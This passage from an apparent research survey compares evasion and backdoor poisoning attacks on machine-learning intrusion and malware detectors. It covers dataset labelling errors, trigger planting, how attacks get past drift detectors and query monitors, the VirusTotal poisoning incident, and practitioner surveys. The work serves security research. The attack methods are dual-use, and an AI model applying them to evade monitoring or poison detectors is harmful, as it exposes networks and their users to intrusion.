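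Five runs, a common number in this literature, are also too few for some statistical tests. Even if a backdoor beat evasion in all five, the two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test could not give a p-value below 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Studies should therefore report the result of each run alongside the average.

### Errors in the benchmark data

A comparison can meet all these conditions and still mislead if the dataset is faulty. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of CIC-IDS2017 in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*.

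One error came from CICFlowMeter, the program that turned packets into flows. A TCP connection normally ends when both sides have sent a closing packet, but the program ended the flow after the first one. The leftover packets became a separate flow, usually two packets long, with the same label as the original. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset.

A second error was that the dataset's creators labelled flows as attacks based on their addresses and time, without checking the content. Many of these flows were failed or empty connections. For instance, the botnet's controller rejected two out of three connection attempts from infected machines, but the creators labelled these attempts as botnet traffic. Engelen and colleagues relabelled such flows as "attempted" and counted them as benign when they retrained a random forest.

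| Category | Flows in original | Flows after correction | Share recognised, original | Share recognised, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 45% | 99% |
| Password guessing on websites | 1,507 | 151 | 85% | 91% |
| Cross-site scripting (a web attack) | 652 | 27 | 11% | 67% |
| Slowhttptest (denial of service) | 5,499 | 1,742 | 99% | 99% |

The random forest's overall accuracy was 99% on both versions, because benign flows and a few large attack categories dominate the data. Researchers who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the errors.

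Errors in the data inflate the raw escape rate in evasion tests. On the original data, the random forest missed 55% of the botnet flows before anyone had altered them. The errors also led it to learn shortcuts, such as recognising botnet traffic by reset packets, which indicate a rejected connection rather than botnet activity. An attacker could seem to evade such a detector by changing a feature that has nothing to do with the attack. If the study doesn't allow changes to that feature, the detector may look robust only because the feature it relies on is fixed.

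For a backdoor, wrong labels can make the trigger easier or harder to learn. Labelling errors create more of the mixed groups in which the trigger helps a model predict the label. CICFlowMeter also sometimes reversed the direction of a flow, which could cause an attack to be labelled "benign". If a clean-label attacker happened to put the trigger into such flows, the model would learn it more easily, much as with a dirty-label attack. Conversely, flows falsely labelled as attacks would weaken the trigger's link to the benign label if they resembled the trigger. Labelling errors can be as common as poisoned flows in a typical attack. Subtraction from Engelen and colleagues' counts gives about 9,100 flows that had attack labels but carried no attack content. These make up 0.4% of the dataset, which is four times the lowest poisoning rate in Severi and colleagues' main experiments on CTU-13.

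Duplicate flows also distort escape rates. Zaro started from a corrected release of almost 2.1 million flows and removed 384,774, nearly all of them exact copies. If a test set contains 300 copies of one flow, a single successful alteration counts as 300 escapes. In a dirty-label attack, unpoisoned copies of a poisoned flow can also make the trigger easier to learn, because the trigger is then the only difference between flows with opposite labels.

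A random split can place near-copies from the same attack session in both the training and test sets, even after duplicates are removed. When Zaro instead trained on earlier flows and tested on later ones, the convolutional network's highest escape rate at ε up to 0.2 rose from 9% to 20%.

The successor dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, has similar problems. Engelen and colleagues found flow-construction errors there too, and Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) studied both datasets in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports many outliers that researchers need to remove before training. Outliers can distort the size of a perturbation if researchers scale each feature by its minimum and maximum. Suppose real flows last up to 120 seconds, but one faulty record gives 12,000. A perturbation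 limit of one tenth of the range then lets the attacker add 1,200 seconds instead of 12.

*Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists repaired versions of both datasets that avoid many of these errors, but not all researchers use them. Ariffin and colleagues' 2026 study includes 5,499 Slowhttptest flows, the same number as the uncorrected release. About two-thirds of those flows carry no attack content, so an attacker gains nothing when a detector labels them benign.

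## What have direct comparisons of the two routes found?

A direct comparison would test the same intrusion detector against a perturbation and a planted trigger, and measure in the same way how often each one avoids detection. Network researchers have mostly compared evasion with label flipping, which plants no trigger. Research on malware files comes closest to a direct comparison. The clearest evidence that the two attacks strengthen each other comes from research on images.

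### Network traffic: evasion against flipped labels

In *Adversarial attacks against supervised machine learning based network intrusion detection systems* (2022), Alshahrani, Alghazzawi and colleagues attacked a decision tree and a logistic regression, which scores each row with a single weighted sum. They trained a GAN on CIC-IDS2017 and used it to generate 50,000 artificial flow records.

For the evasion test, they trained both models on 70% of the original data and added the artificial records to the test set. For the poisoning test, they took a 5% sample of the original data and added the artificial records to its training portion. They randomly changed the labels on 75% of the artificial records, so about a quarter of the training set had false labels. The poisoning used no trigger, and they tested the poisoned models on ordinary records.

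| Test | Measure | Decision tree | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Accuracy | 99% before, 94% after | 99% before, 96% after |
| Evasion | Recall | 93% before, 78% after | 62% before, 50% after |
| Poisoning | Accuracy | 98% before, 97.8% after | 98.8% before, 98% after |
| Poisoning | Recall | 50% before, 50% after | 61% before, 51% after |

Alshahrani and colleagues had expected poisoning to do more damage than evasion. Accuracy fell more under evasion, but the two tests measured it on different records, since only the evasion test included the artificial ones. The recall results also differed from the accuracy results, with logistic regression losing 12 points of recall to evasion and 10 to poisoning. The decision tree in the poisoning test had a recall of only 50% before poisoning, probably because a 5% sample contains few examples of the rarer attacks.

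The accuracy figures also hide how badly the models handled the artificial records, which made up only about 6% of the enlarged test set. If the tree still classified 99% of the original records correctly, it must have been right on only about 9% of the artificial ones. The same calculation gives about 45% for logistic regression. (Because the published accuracies are rounded, either figure could be off by some 17 points.)

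Even these estimates don't measure how often attacks escape detection, because the models sorted traffic into seven categories and an error could also be a false alarm or a confusion between two attacks. The GAN also generated its records from random noise instead of altering real attacks, and nobody checked whether the records labelled as floods described flood attacks.

The artificial records may also explain why the poisoning had so little effect on the tree. If they differed greatly from real traffic, as the models' errors on them suggest, the tree could have fitted their false labels in separate leaves that ordinary test records never reach. A backdoor attacker wants such a leaf but also needs a way to steer later attacks into it, which random label flipping doesn't provide.

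Other network studies pair the same two attacks. *Launching Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection* (2021) used falsified labels and the fast gradient sign method on Bot-IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, and found that an attacker had a significant chance of success with either. *An adversarial attack framework for deep learning-based NIDS*, a thesis, combines label flipping with two evasion methods: the fast gradient sign method and one that uses a saliency map, which ranks features by their influence on the output. *Adversarial attacks against a machine learning based intrusion detection system* covers poisoning and evasion of a random forest.

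Talty, Stockdale and Bastian (2021), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Poisoning and Evasion Attacks in Network Intrusion Detection*, also tested both routes, with military networks in mind. They conclude that evasion is "especially effective in this setting". However, they describe poisoning as degrading a model's ability to detect malicious activity, so their conclusion doesn't establish how evasion compares with a backdoor.

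Label flipping is a poor stand-in for a backdoor because the two attacks affect a model differently. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested both on two sets of small images, handwritten digits and clothing. Label flipping visibly lowered ordinary accuracy. The backdoors succeeded 96.7% to 100% of the time, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.2 percentage points for the digits and 3.3 for the clothing. Researchers who judge poisoning by lost accuracy would therefore rate these backdoors as failures, even though they nearly always worked.

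### Malware files: one pattern used both ways

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) made the best-matched comparison in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, using the same universal perturbation for evasion and as a clean-label trigger. They tested it on classifiers that recognise malware from a file's features, with one dataset of Windows programs and another of Android apps. Their attacker had 10% of the victim's initial training data and used it to train surrogate models.

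If MLP is a surrogate neural network that classifies files, the attacker looks for the change u that

minimises the loss between MLP(x + u) and the label "benign", over many malware files x.

Yang and colleagues also tried a surrogate autoencoder, where the attacker picks the u that brings altered malware closest to the average benign file in the autoencoder's compressed form. In either case, the attacker can only increase features, since removing parts of a program may break it. The attacker could alter only 17 of a Windows program's 2,381 features. For Android apps, Yang and colleagues assumed the attacker could add any of the 16,978 components that the features record.

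For evasion, the attacker adds u to malware and does not change the training data. For poisoning, the attacker also adds u to benign files, which keep their correct labels and enter the victim's next training set. The table gives the share of altered malware that the classifier labelled benign, averaged over 30 runs. The poisoned models' training data included 1,000 poisoned Windows files (about 3% of the data) or 4,000 poisoned Android files (about 5%). The Windows limits apply to features scaled from 0 to 1.

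| Limit on the change | Classifier surrogate, clean model | Classifier surrogate, poisoned model | Small autoencoder surrogate, clean model | Small autoencoder surrogate, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 0.25 | 77.7% | 85.5% | 78.5% | 73.7% |
| Windows, 0.5 | 97.6% | 99.9% | 92.5% | 84.7% |
| Windows, 1 | 100% | 100% | 95.6% | 91.3% |
| Android, 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% | 72.2% | 87.3% |
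| Android, 200 features | 98.3% | 99.9% | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| Android, 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% | 95.4% | 99.7% |

The pattern is the same in both attacks, so the clean-model columns serve as the control. Poisoning helped most when the attacker could make only small changes. With the classifier surrogate, it added about 16 points on Android and 8 on Windows at the tightest limits. At the loosest limits, it added about one point on Android and nothing on Windows, because almost all the malware already got past the clean model.

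On Windows, the success rate of the small autoencoder's pattern was 4 to 8 percentage points lower after poisoning. This is unlikely to be chance if the poisoned runs varied about as much as the clean ones. The number of poisoned files doesn't explain the drop either. At the loosest limit, the success rate was 95.6% with no poisoned files, 87.1% with 100 and 91.3% with 1,000. Yang and colleagues don't discuss the drop, but it means an attacker can't assume that planting a pattern will strengthen it.

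The experiment measures only how much poisoning adds to a pattern designed for evasion, and such a pattern leaves little room for improvement. A trigger with no effect on a clean model, like the fixed patch in Huang and colleagues' image tests, might succeed through poisoning alone, with a far smaller change to the file. Yang and colleagues didn't test such a trigger, so their results don't show that evasion generally works as well as a backdoor.

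### Getting past the classifier but not the drift detector

Malware changes over time, which is called drift, so some operators run a second model, a drift detector, that looks for files unlike the training data. In Yang and colleagues' setup, a person inspects the 500 files with the highest drift scores, which made up 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android files in the month they studied. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware benign and the drift detector ranks it below the top 500.

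The success rates against each component separately don't determine the success rate against both. If 70% of the malware passes the classifier and 60% passes the drift detector, the share that passes both can be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how much the two sets of files overlap. In general, if the shares that pass each component are a and b, the share that passes both is between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b.

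A stronger attack on the classifier can also make the drift detector's job easier. One of the two drift detectors, CADE, uses an autoencoder that learns to place benign files near one another and away from malware. It measures a file's distance d from the centre of each class and computes

score = |d − m| / (c · m),

where m is the median distance for that class's training files and c is a constant. The file's final drift score is the lower of its benign and malware scores. A large perturbation may carry malware well past the classifier's boundary to a place where no training file lies. The classifier is then confident that the file is benign, while CADE finds it far from both centres and sends it to the analyst.

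Yang and colleagues found this conflict on both datasets. Enlarging an already large perturbation could lower overall success against the classifier and CADE together. On the Android dataset, overall success fell with two of the three surrogates when the attacker could alter 100 features instead of 50. It rose again at 200, when the attacker could also choose from a longer list of influential features. Patterns computed on the surrogate classifier lost more of their success than those computed on an autoencoder, because only the autoencoder's loss keeps altered malware close to the benign centre.

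The other drift detector, Transcendent, gives different results on the same files because it draws a boundary between benign files and malware and flags files near that boundary as doubtful. It classifies a file far on the benign side as typical, even if the file is nowhere near the benign centre. Large perturbations from the surrogate classifier therefore worked better against Transcendent than those from an autoencoder. An attacker who doesn't know which drift detector the operator uses can't tell which kind of perturbation to choose.

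Poisoning creates a further difficulty because the victim also retrains the drift detector on the poisoned files. Adding more poisoned files hardly changed success against the classifier but could lower overall success. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's second task, reconstructing each file from its compressed form, which requires it to keep the poisoned files distinguishable from one another. Space around the benign centre is limited, so the autoencoder learns to move files with the trigger outwards.

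Their measurements mostly fit this account. On Windows, with a victim autoencoder that compressed each file to eight numbers, the average distance from triggered files to the benign centre rose from 1.15 with 100 poisoned files to 2.33 with 1,000. (The attacker had computed the trigger on an autoencoder of the same size.) The distance didn't grow when the autoencoder had more capacity, with 128 numbers per file. On Android, where files have many more features, the distance grew even with 128 numbers.

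A network operator who runs an autoencoder alongside a classifier might benefit from the same conflict. However, Yang and colleagues studied only malware files, and every file they added to the retraining data was poisoned. In practice, the poisoned files would be mixed with other new ones.

### Malware files: poisoning without a trigger

Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, also used the same altered files for both evasion and poisoning, but without a trigger. They ran eight versions of existing attack programs on Windows files. Some rewrote leftover header fields that modern Windows ignores, while others added content to unused space or to the end of a file. The researchers altered malware to look benign and benign files to look malicious. The altered benign files can cause false alarms and make users lose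 trust in their antivirus software.

To measure evasion, the researchers tested the altered files on the models that the attack programs had targeted. To measure poisoning, they added the altered files to the training data of a boosted-tree model and recorded how much unaltered malware the resulting model caught. The table gives results for malware altered by four of the attack programs. The last column shows the share of unaltered malware detected after poisoning, with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms. That share was 62.4% before poisoning.

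| How the attack altered the malware | Model it targeted | Evasion rate | Detection after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote old header fields (Partial-DOS) | Neural network | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| Tried combinations of edits (MAB-Malware) | Boosted trees | 74.8% | 60.4% |
| Filled unused space using gradients (FGSM) | Neural network | 42.2% | 59.8% |
| Added content from benign programs (GAMMA) | Neural network | 36.3% | 63.8% |

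Files that evaded one model almost every time did little damage when used to train another. The added benign content even coincided with slightly better detection. The change of model may explain much of the mismatch, because the neural network reads a program's raw bytes, while the boosted trees use summary features that a few rewritten header bytes barely affect. But MAB-Malware had also targeted boosted trees in the evasion test, and poisoning with its files lowered detection by only two points.

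The labels are another likely reason. Kozák and Jureček describe the poisoned files as replacing genuine files of one class, which implies that altered malware kept the label "malware". Training on correctly labelled evasive files is a standard defence called adversarial training, so there was no strong reason to expect this poisoning to help malware evade detection.

When Kozák and Jureček combined the output of all the attack programs in a larger training set, altered benign files did somewhat more harm than altered malware. At 10% contamination and a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 83.9% of malware with altered benign files and 86.1% with altered malware. This fits the earlier worked example, in which benign flows that resembled attacks were the most useful carriers for a clean-label trigger. The altered files here had no trigger, so they could only make malware in general harder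 to detect.

The models in the single-program tests were also weak. Kozák and Jureček had few benign files and limited each training set to 2,000 files. They acknowledge that a baseline of 62.4% makes it hard to compare the damage done by different files.

### Why the two attacks can reinforce each other

An attacker with access to both training and test data doesn't have to choose between the routes. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, treat changes to the input and changes to the model as two ways of paying for the same misclassification. Changing the input makes it look less like the original. Changing the model risks altering its answers on other inputs, which may reveal the attack. Their attacker chooses the altered input x and the model's parameters θ together to

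minimise ℓ(x; θ) + λ ℓ_f(x) + ν ℓ_s(θ).

The loss ℓ is small when the model gives the label the attacker wants. The term ℓ_f measures the change to the input, and ℓ_s measures the share of other inputs on which the altered model disagrees with the original. The weights λ and ν set how much each of these two terms matters to the attacker. In practice, the attacker alternates between adjusting the input to suit the current model and adjusting the model to suit the current input. Pang and colleagues treat a backdoor trigger as a universal perturbation planted in the model, the special case in which many inputs share the same change.

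A geometric argument suggests why combining evasion with poisoning should help. Evasion moves an input across the model's decision boundary. Poisoning leaves the input in place and makes the boundary bulge out to enclose it, so the model also misclassifies any other input inside the bulge. If the attacker moves the input a tenth of the way to the boundary, the bulge needs to be only nine tenths as high, and its volume shrinks by much more than a tenth.

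The volume of a shallow bulge shaped like part of a sphere in d dimensions is roughly proportional to its height raised to the power (d + 1)/2. Cutting the height by a tenth reduces the volume by 19% in three dimensions and by about 93% in 50 dimensions, a number Pang and colleagues use in an illustration. A small change to the input can therefore remove most of the damage to other inputs. Real boundaries are less regular, and Pang and colleagues offer the sphere only as an approximation.

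Their experiments on images show a similar but weaker effect. On traffic signs, by combining the two attacks, the attacker could cut the damage to other inputs by almost half compared with poisoning alone, while changing the input only 5% as much as evasion alone would require.

One experiment on photographs of skin lesions gave the attacker a fifth of each budget, one for changing the input and one for changing the model. The model's average confidence in the wrong label was about 0.25 when only the input was changed, about 0.4 when only the model was changed, and above 0.8 when both were. These figures are confidences rather than escape rates, and the joint attacker had two budgets while the others had one.

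A fairer test of joint optimisation compares two backdoors. Pang and colleagues modified an existing attack, which designs its trigger first and then trains the model, to optimise both together. With triggers of the same size and transparency, the joint version's success rate was up to 39 percentage points higher on traffic signs and 36 points higher on a standard set of small photographs.

The attacker in that study could set the model's parameters directly and hand the finished model to the victim. An attacker who can only insert traffic into a training set has much less control, so they may not achieve gains this large.

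### Combined attacks on network traffic

*TrojanFlow*, the padding attack on traffic classifiers, uses a similar idea. The attacker trains the padding generator and the classifier in alternation, so that each adapts to the other. Like evasion, the attack tailors its change to each flow, but the attacker has also trained the classifier to respond to that change.

The joint training also kept the added traffic small. TrojanFlow's padding increased traffic volume by only 0.02%, compared with 9% for the BadNets-style trigger, a block of 16 maximum-length packets. A second fixed trigger, a wave pattern in the packet lengths, succeeded 62% and 56% of the time on the two classifiers but increased traffic by 41%. TrojanFlow's classifiers were also more accurate on clean traffic, at 97.6% and 98.3%, compared with 91.8% to 96.6% for the others.

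Ning, Xin and Wu argue that backdoors are more practical than evasion, but their experiments include no evasion attack. Some of their arguments are also weak for intrusion detection. They say that evasion needs a computationally intensive search for every flow, which isn't true of a universal perturbation or of the pre-trained agent that Domico and colleagues tested. They also say that evasion has trouble reaching one chosen class among many, but an intrusion detector may have only two classes. Their point that cutting a flow into segments can disrupt a delicate perturbation is stronger, though it applies to fixed triggers too.

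Ning, Xin and Wu don't report how well the padding works on a clean model. Such small changes might have very little effect there, in which case nearly all the success would come from the poisoned training. The results also don't measure how often attacks escape detection, because the classifiers sorted applications rather than attacks.

*VulnerGAN* combines the two routes in an attack on intrusion detectors. It argues that existing attacks take too long and can't balance escape rate with attack effectiveness. It targets a black-box detector that learns online, which means it keeps training on new traffic. The attack uses a GAN to compute both poisoning samples and adversarial samples from weaknesses in the model. Fuzzing helps the GAN's training converge, as does model extraction, which builds a surrogate from a model's responses. The aim is to let one chosen kind of attack traffic through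 without affecting how well the detector recognises other attacks.

The abstract reports improvements over "state-of-the-art algorithms" of 33.28% in concealment, 18.48% in aggressiveness and 46.32% in timeliness, but it doesn't define these measures or name the algorithms. Concealment may correspond to the escape rate, but the 33.28% could then be either a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If an earlier attack had an escape rate of 60%, a relative gain would raise it to about 80% and a percentage-point gain to about 93%. The figures also don't separate the contributions of the two routes. Separating them would require testing the same adversarial samples on a clean model.

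## Which route demands more of the attacker?

An attack with a high escape rate is useful only to an attacker who can meet its requirements. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* describes these requirements as five kinds of power over a machine-learning detector: reading or changing its training data, knowing its features, knowing the trained model, seeing its output for chosen inputs, and altering either real traffic or the feature rows computed from it. The paper excludes attackers with direct access to the detector, because they could get past it without fooling a model.

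The table compares three attacks on these powers and on their practical burdens.

| | Evasion tailored to each flow | Universal perturbation | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to training data | None, though similar traffic helps | None, though similar traffic helps | Must get poisoned examples into it |
| Control of labels | None | None | None if clean-label, some if dirty-label |
| Knowledge of the model | The model, a surrogate or its answers to queries | The same, but only while computing the perturbation | Its features, plus a surrogate or queries to choose the trigger |
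| Queries | None with a surrogate, otherwise hundreds to tens of thousands per success | None with a surrogate, otherwise many, but only once | None with a surrogate |
| Timing | Any time after deployment | Any time after deployment | Before training, then a wait for the new model |
| Effort per attack | A new search, plus extra traffic or delay | Extra traffic or delay | Extra traffic |
| Risk of discovery | Queries and failed attacks | Failed attacks | Poisoned traffic, then failed attacks |
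| How long the advantage lasts | Until the model changes enough | Until the model changes enough | Until the operator removes the backdoor or retrains without it |

### Four ways into a training set

An organisation that runs its own detector can take benign examples from its regular traffic and malicious ones from simulations or external security feeds, according to *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. If it buys a finished detector, the vendor chooses the training data and the customer usually can't inspect it. An attacker might therefore poison the detector through the victim's own traffic, shared threat intelligence, public datasets or outsourced training.

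Severi and colleagues' attacker poisons the training data with traffic from one or a few machines they control on the victim's network, which limits the poisoning rate. If the operator records 1,000 equally active machines, one hijacked machine can poison at most 0.1% of the training windows, and the attacker needs ten to reach 1%. Against gradient boosting, the attack has a success rate of up to 70% at 0.1% poisoning and up to 95% at 1%. The attacker could raise a machine's share by having it contact more ports, since each port gets its own window, but the extra activity might attract attention.

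An evader also needs a hijacked machine if the malware reports to its controller from inside the network. The poisoner has to control one for longer, from before the training traffic is recorded until the new model is in use, while the existing detector monitors the machine. The evidence for poisoning through a hijacked machine comes from experiments, and none of the incidents described below involved it.

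Shared threat intelligence is the better-documented route for poisoned data. VirusTotal is a website that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products and shares the files with security companies. According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many samples had arrived within a short time. All the samples had the same compile time, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities. Someone had made them from an original file with metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code. The original case record, which credits McAfee's Christiaan Beek, states that several vendors began to classify the files as that ransomware, although most of the files wouldn't run.

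The case is good evidence that a stranger can get data into the training sets of security companies. But the files trained the models to detect ransomware where there was none, which would cause false alarms. An intruder needs the models to miss an attack, and a feed of suspected malware is a poor place to plant examples labelled benign. Nobody has identified the person who uploaded the files or reported a trigger in them.

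Public datasets let an attacker poison data at its source, without any contact with the victim. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI, and 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data. However, only 47.1% of that group used no public data, and 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. These figures cover all uses of AI, and only 13.7% of the participants worked in cybersecurity. Public traffic recordings are also less useful to an operator than to a researcher, because the detector has to learn what is normal on the operator's own network.

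Outsourced training gives an attacker the most control. Severi and colleagues doubt that security companies still allow it. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, however, 48.1% of participants took models from third parties and trained them further on their own data, and only 24.3% used no third-party models. Both claims may be true, since security companies are probably more careful than the average AI user. Severi and colleagues' argument also applies better to companies that build detectors than to their customers, who have to trust the vendor's training.

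Recent work outside intrusion detection suggests that the supply chain is still a concern. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, including Severi (2026), discuss how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The security company Trend Micro has also documented what it describes as a real-world data poisoning attack on a cloud-hosted model, though the model was not an intrusion detector.

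### Attacks outside the laboratory

The VirusTotal case appears in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE. Eykholt and colleagues reviewed four other ATLAS cases that involve evasion or could have led to it.

Two of the cases concern security products. Proofpoint, an email security company, attached its model's scores to the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent many emails, collected the scores, trained a surrogate model on them and used it to design emails that evaded the filter. In the other, researchers at Kaspersky attacked their own company's malware detector. They assumed that an attacker could upload a file's features to a service and get back a label, which was enough to train a surrogate and evade the original.

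The remaining cases are further from intrusion detection. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, left source code and credentials exposed on a misconfigured server, and an attacker could have used them to download its models. In the fourth case, the only one with known criminals, two fraudsters got past a Chinese facial recognition system in 2018 by animating photographs with a deepfake app and feeding the result directly into a modified phone. They used the false identities to issue fake tax invoices.

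These cases are weak evidence of a threat from criminals. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed ATLAS cases and well-known papers on "practical" attacks. It objected, among other things, that academics often carried out the attack without malice, which leaves it unclear who would want to do so in real life. Eykholt and colleagues found that attackers typically had some way to make unlimited queries, and that the defenders didn't try to stop them. A network intrusion detector doesn't normally give outsiders a way to make such queries.

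Criminals who evade learning systems seem to use simple methods. Eykholt and colleagues cite a study of a deployed phishing-website detector, in which Apruzzese and colleagues found small traces of evasion. The attackers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words, and none had used a published attack algorithm. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients in its own attack but acknowledges that a real attacker might try random changes and keep the best ones.

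ATLAS and these studies therefore contain more examples of evasion than of poisoning, but none of the cases above involved a detector that monitors network traffic. Incident counts are also a poor measure of how often attacks succeed, because a successful evasion or backdoor raises no alarm.

### What practitioners fear and what they have met

In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft asked 28 organisations which attack on machine learning would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning, four a backdoored model and two adversarial examples (evasion). (The published counts for all attacks add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one.) Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning stood out because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post offensive messages. The answers don't show which attack the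 organisations thought most likely. Most of the organisations were more worried about conventional attacks, and one analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware.

In a larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners about their actual experience. Of the 24 who said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of these attacks were evasion and two were poisoning.

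Even these five reports are uncertain. Two of the evasion reports concerned image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The third was about job seekers who sent mass applications to find out what worked. One poisoning report gave no details except that models were retrained to produce false outputs. The other described employees of a partner company who had to label training data, felt threatened by automation, and delayed or sabotaged the work. This sabotage is a dirty-label attack by insiders, which the focus on clean-label poisoning leaves out.

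The 15 participants from security companies rated both backdoors (p = 0.002) and evasion (p = 0.02) as more relevant than the other participants did. Only the result for backdoors remains significant if the threshold is adjusted for the five attacks in the survey. Across all participants, the most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data. For evasion, it was that outsiders couldn't reach the data the model would classify.

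The 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues allows a rough comparison of exposure to the two attacks. In the survey, 4.7% of participants gave outsiders the access a backdoor requires, to both the training data and the finished model's inputs. About seven times as many, 34.6%, gave the access needed for evasion without knowledge of the model. Evasion with full knowledge of the model was possible in only 4.1% of cases.

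This comparison fits intrusion detectors badly. A detector accepts traffic from almost anyone but doesn't show the sender its verdict, and only 7.4% of participants described a system that took outsiders' inputs without returning outputs. The backdoor figure also covers only direct access to the final training set, so it excludes attackers who poison a public source or send traffic that the operator later records.

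Research on both routes has assumed more access than most of these systems allow. According to Grosse and colleagues, 20 of 32 backdoor papers in an earlier review altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, compared with 0.1% to 1% in Severi and colleagues' work. For evasion, 36.5% of participants allowed no queries and about another 15.5% allowed fewer than 100. Even the method that needed the fewest queries in Zhang and colleagues' tests averaged 357 per success.

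### Is evasion too expensive, or poisoning too unrealistic?

Severi and colleagues argue that poisoning is realistic because security classifiers need ever more data, and an attacker can supply some of it. In their conference slides, they call evasion effective but "expensive to run at inference-time", because each sample needs a different perturbation.

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), however, write in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* that poisoning and backdoors are less frequent against deployed systems and require access to the training pipeline, whereas evasion matches what real attackers can do. They give no incident data to support this, and they describe many obstacles to evasion. For example, frequent probing can set off alarms, and attacks developed on a surrogate model often fail to transfer to another network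 traffic detector.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Mohamed elShehaby and Ashraf Matrawy, argues that an outsider can't see a detector's output and usually doesn't know which features it computes. An attacker who had taken over the detector to get its output could try changes until one worked, and would no longer need a sophisticated attack. The review covers only evasion, so it doesn't show that poisoning is easier.

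The strongest part of the case for poisoning is that an evader who queries the model for feedback risks detection. Eykholt and colleagues tested this risk on an image classifier. Without monitoring, a gradient attack needed about seven queries on average, and an attack based on the model's scores needed about 63. When they added a simple monitor that compared each query with the previous 50, the gradient attacker succeeded in only 35 of 100 trials, each time in the first round, and the monitor caught the other 65 in the second. An attacker could avoid such a monitor by inserting enough harmless queries between the suspicious ones, but this took more time and required a good guess at how many past queries the monitor stored.

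A weaker argument is that evasion demands more because the attacker must compute a new perturbation for every sample. This doesn't apply to universal perturbations and hardly applies to pre-trained agents. A backdoor also takes effort at test time, because sending the trigger can require as many as 50 extra connections.

Blind perturbations demand even less of the attacker, since they require neither queries nor knowledge of the model. In one attack that elShehaby and Matrawy review, malware on an infected machine adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to its packets. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites the view that such simple changes are the most practical form of evasion. But elShehaby and Matrawy warn that they can make the attack easier to detect, and an attacker without feedback wouldn't know if this had happened.

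A poisoner needs sample traffic, and so does an evader who wants a better chance of success than blind changes give. In *Adv-Bot*, Debicha and colleagues trained surrogate models and then altered the duration, packets and bytes of botnet traffic. Debatty's 2023 summary of that work, also titled *Adv-Bot*, concludes that evading a detector without knowing its design is entirely possible. elShehaby and Matrawy object that the attacker had half of the target's training data, which nobody could get just by recording some network traffic. Severi and colleagues' poisoner had less, but still received 15% of the labelled traffic from the period used for testing.

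An attacker without a machine on the victim's network or another way into the training set can only use evasion. If the attacker already controls such a machine and can wait, poisoning adds less of a burden than Ennaji and colleagues imply. That attacker's main problem is not knowing whether the detector will learn the backdoor.

### When does planting a backdoor pay?

In the invented example used earlier to compare escape rates, a trigger got 94.7% of flows past a poisoned model and a perturbation got 73.7% past a clean one. If the attacker succeeds in planting the backdoor with probability p, and no flow with the trigger escapes when the attempt fails, the backdoor's expected escape rate is 94.7% × p. This exceeds the perturbation's 73.7% only if p is greater than 73.7 / 94.7, or about 78%.

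That condition is demanding because the operator must train on the attacker's traffic and label it benign, and the model must then learn the trigger. If these three steps are independent and equally likely to succeed, each needs a chance of about 92% to give a combined chance of about 78% (0.92³ ≈ 0.78). Severi and colleagues put their poisoned windows directly into the training set with the correct labels, so their success rates cover only the last step.

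The condition is much easier to meet if the trigger has some effect on a clean model. Let b be the trigger's escape rate on the poisoned model, c its rate on the clean model and u the perturbation's rate. Poisoning gives more expected escapes if

p > (u − c) / (b − c).

In the example, c was 63.2%, so the threshold falls to 10.5 / 31.5, or one in three. If the attacker uses the universal perturbation itself as the trigger, c equals u. The threshold is then zero, provided that poisoning strengthens the pattern, as it did in most of Yang and colleagues' malware tests. If the poisoning has no effect, the attacker can still use ordinary evasion.

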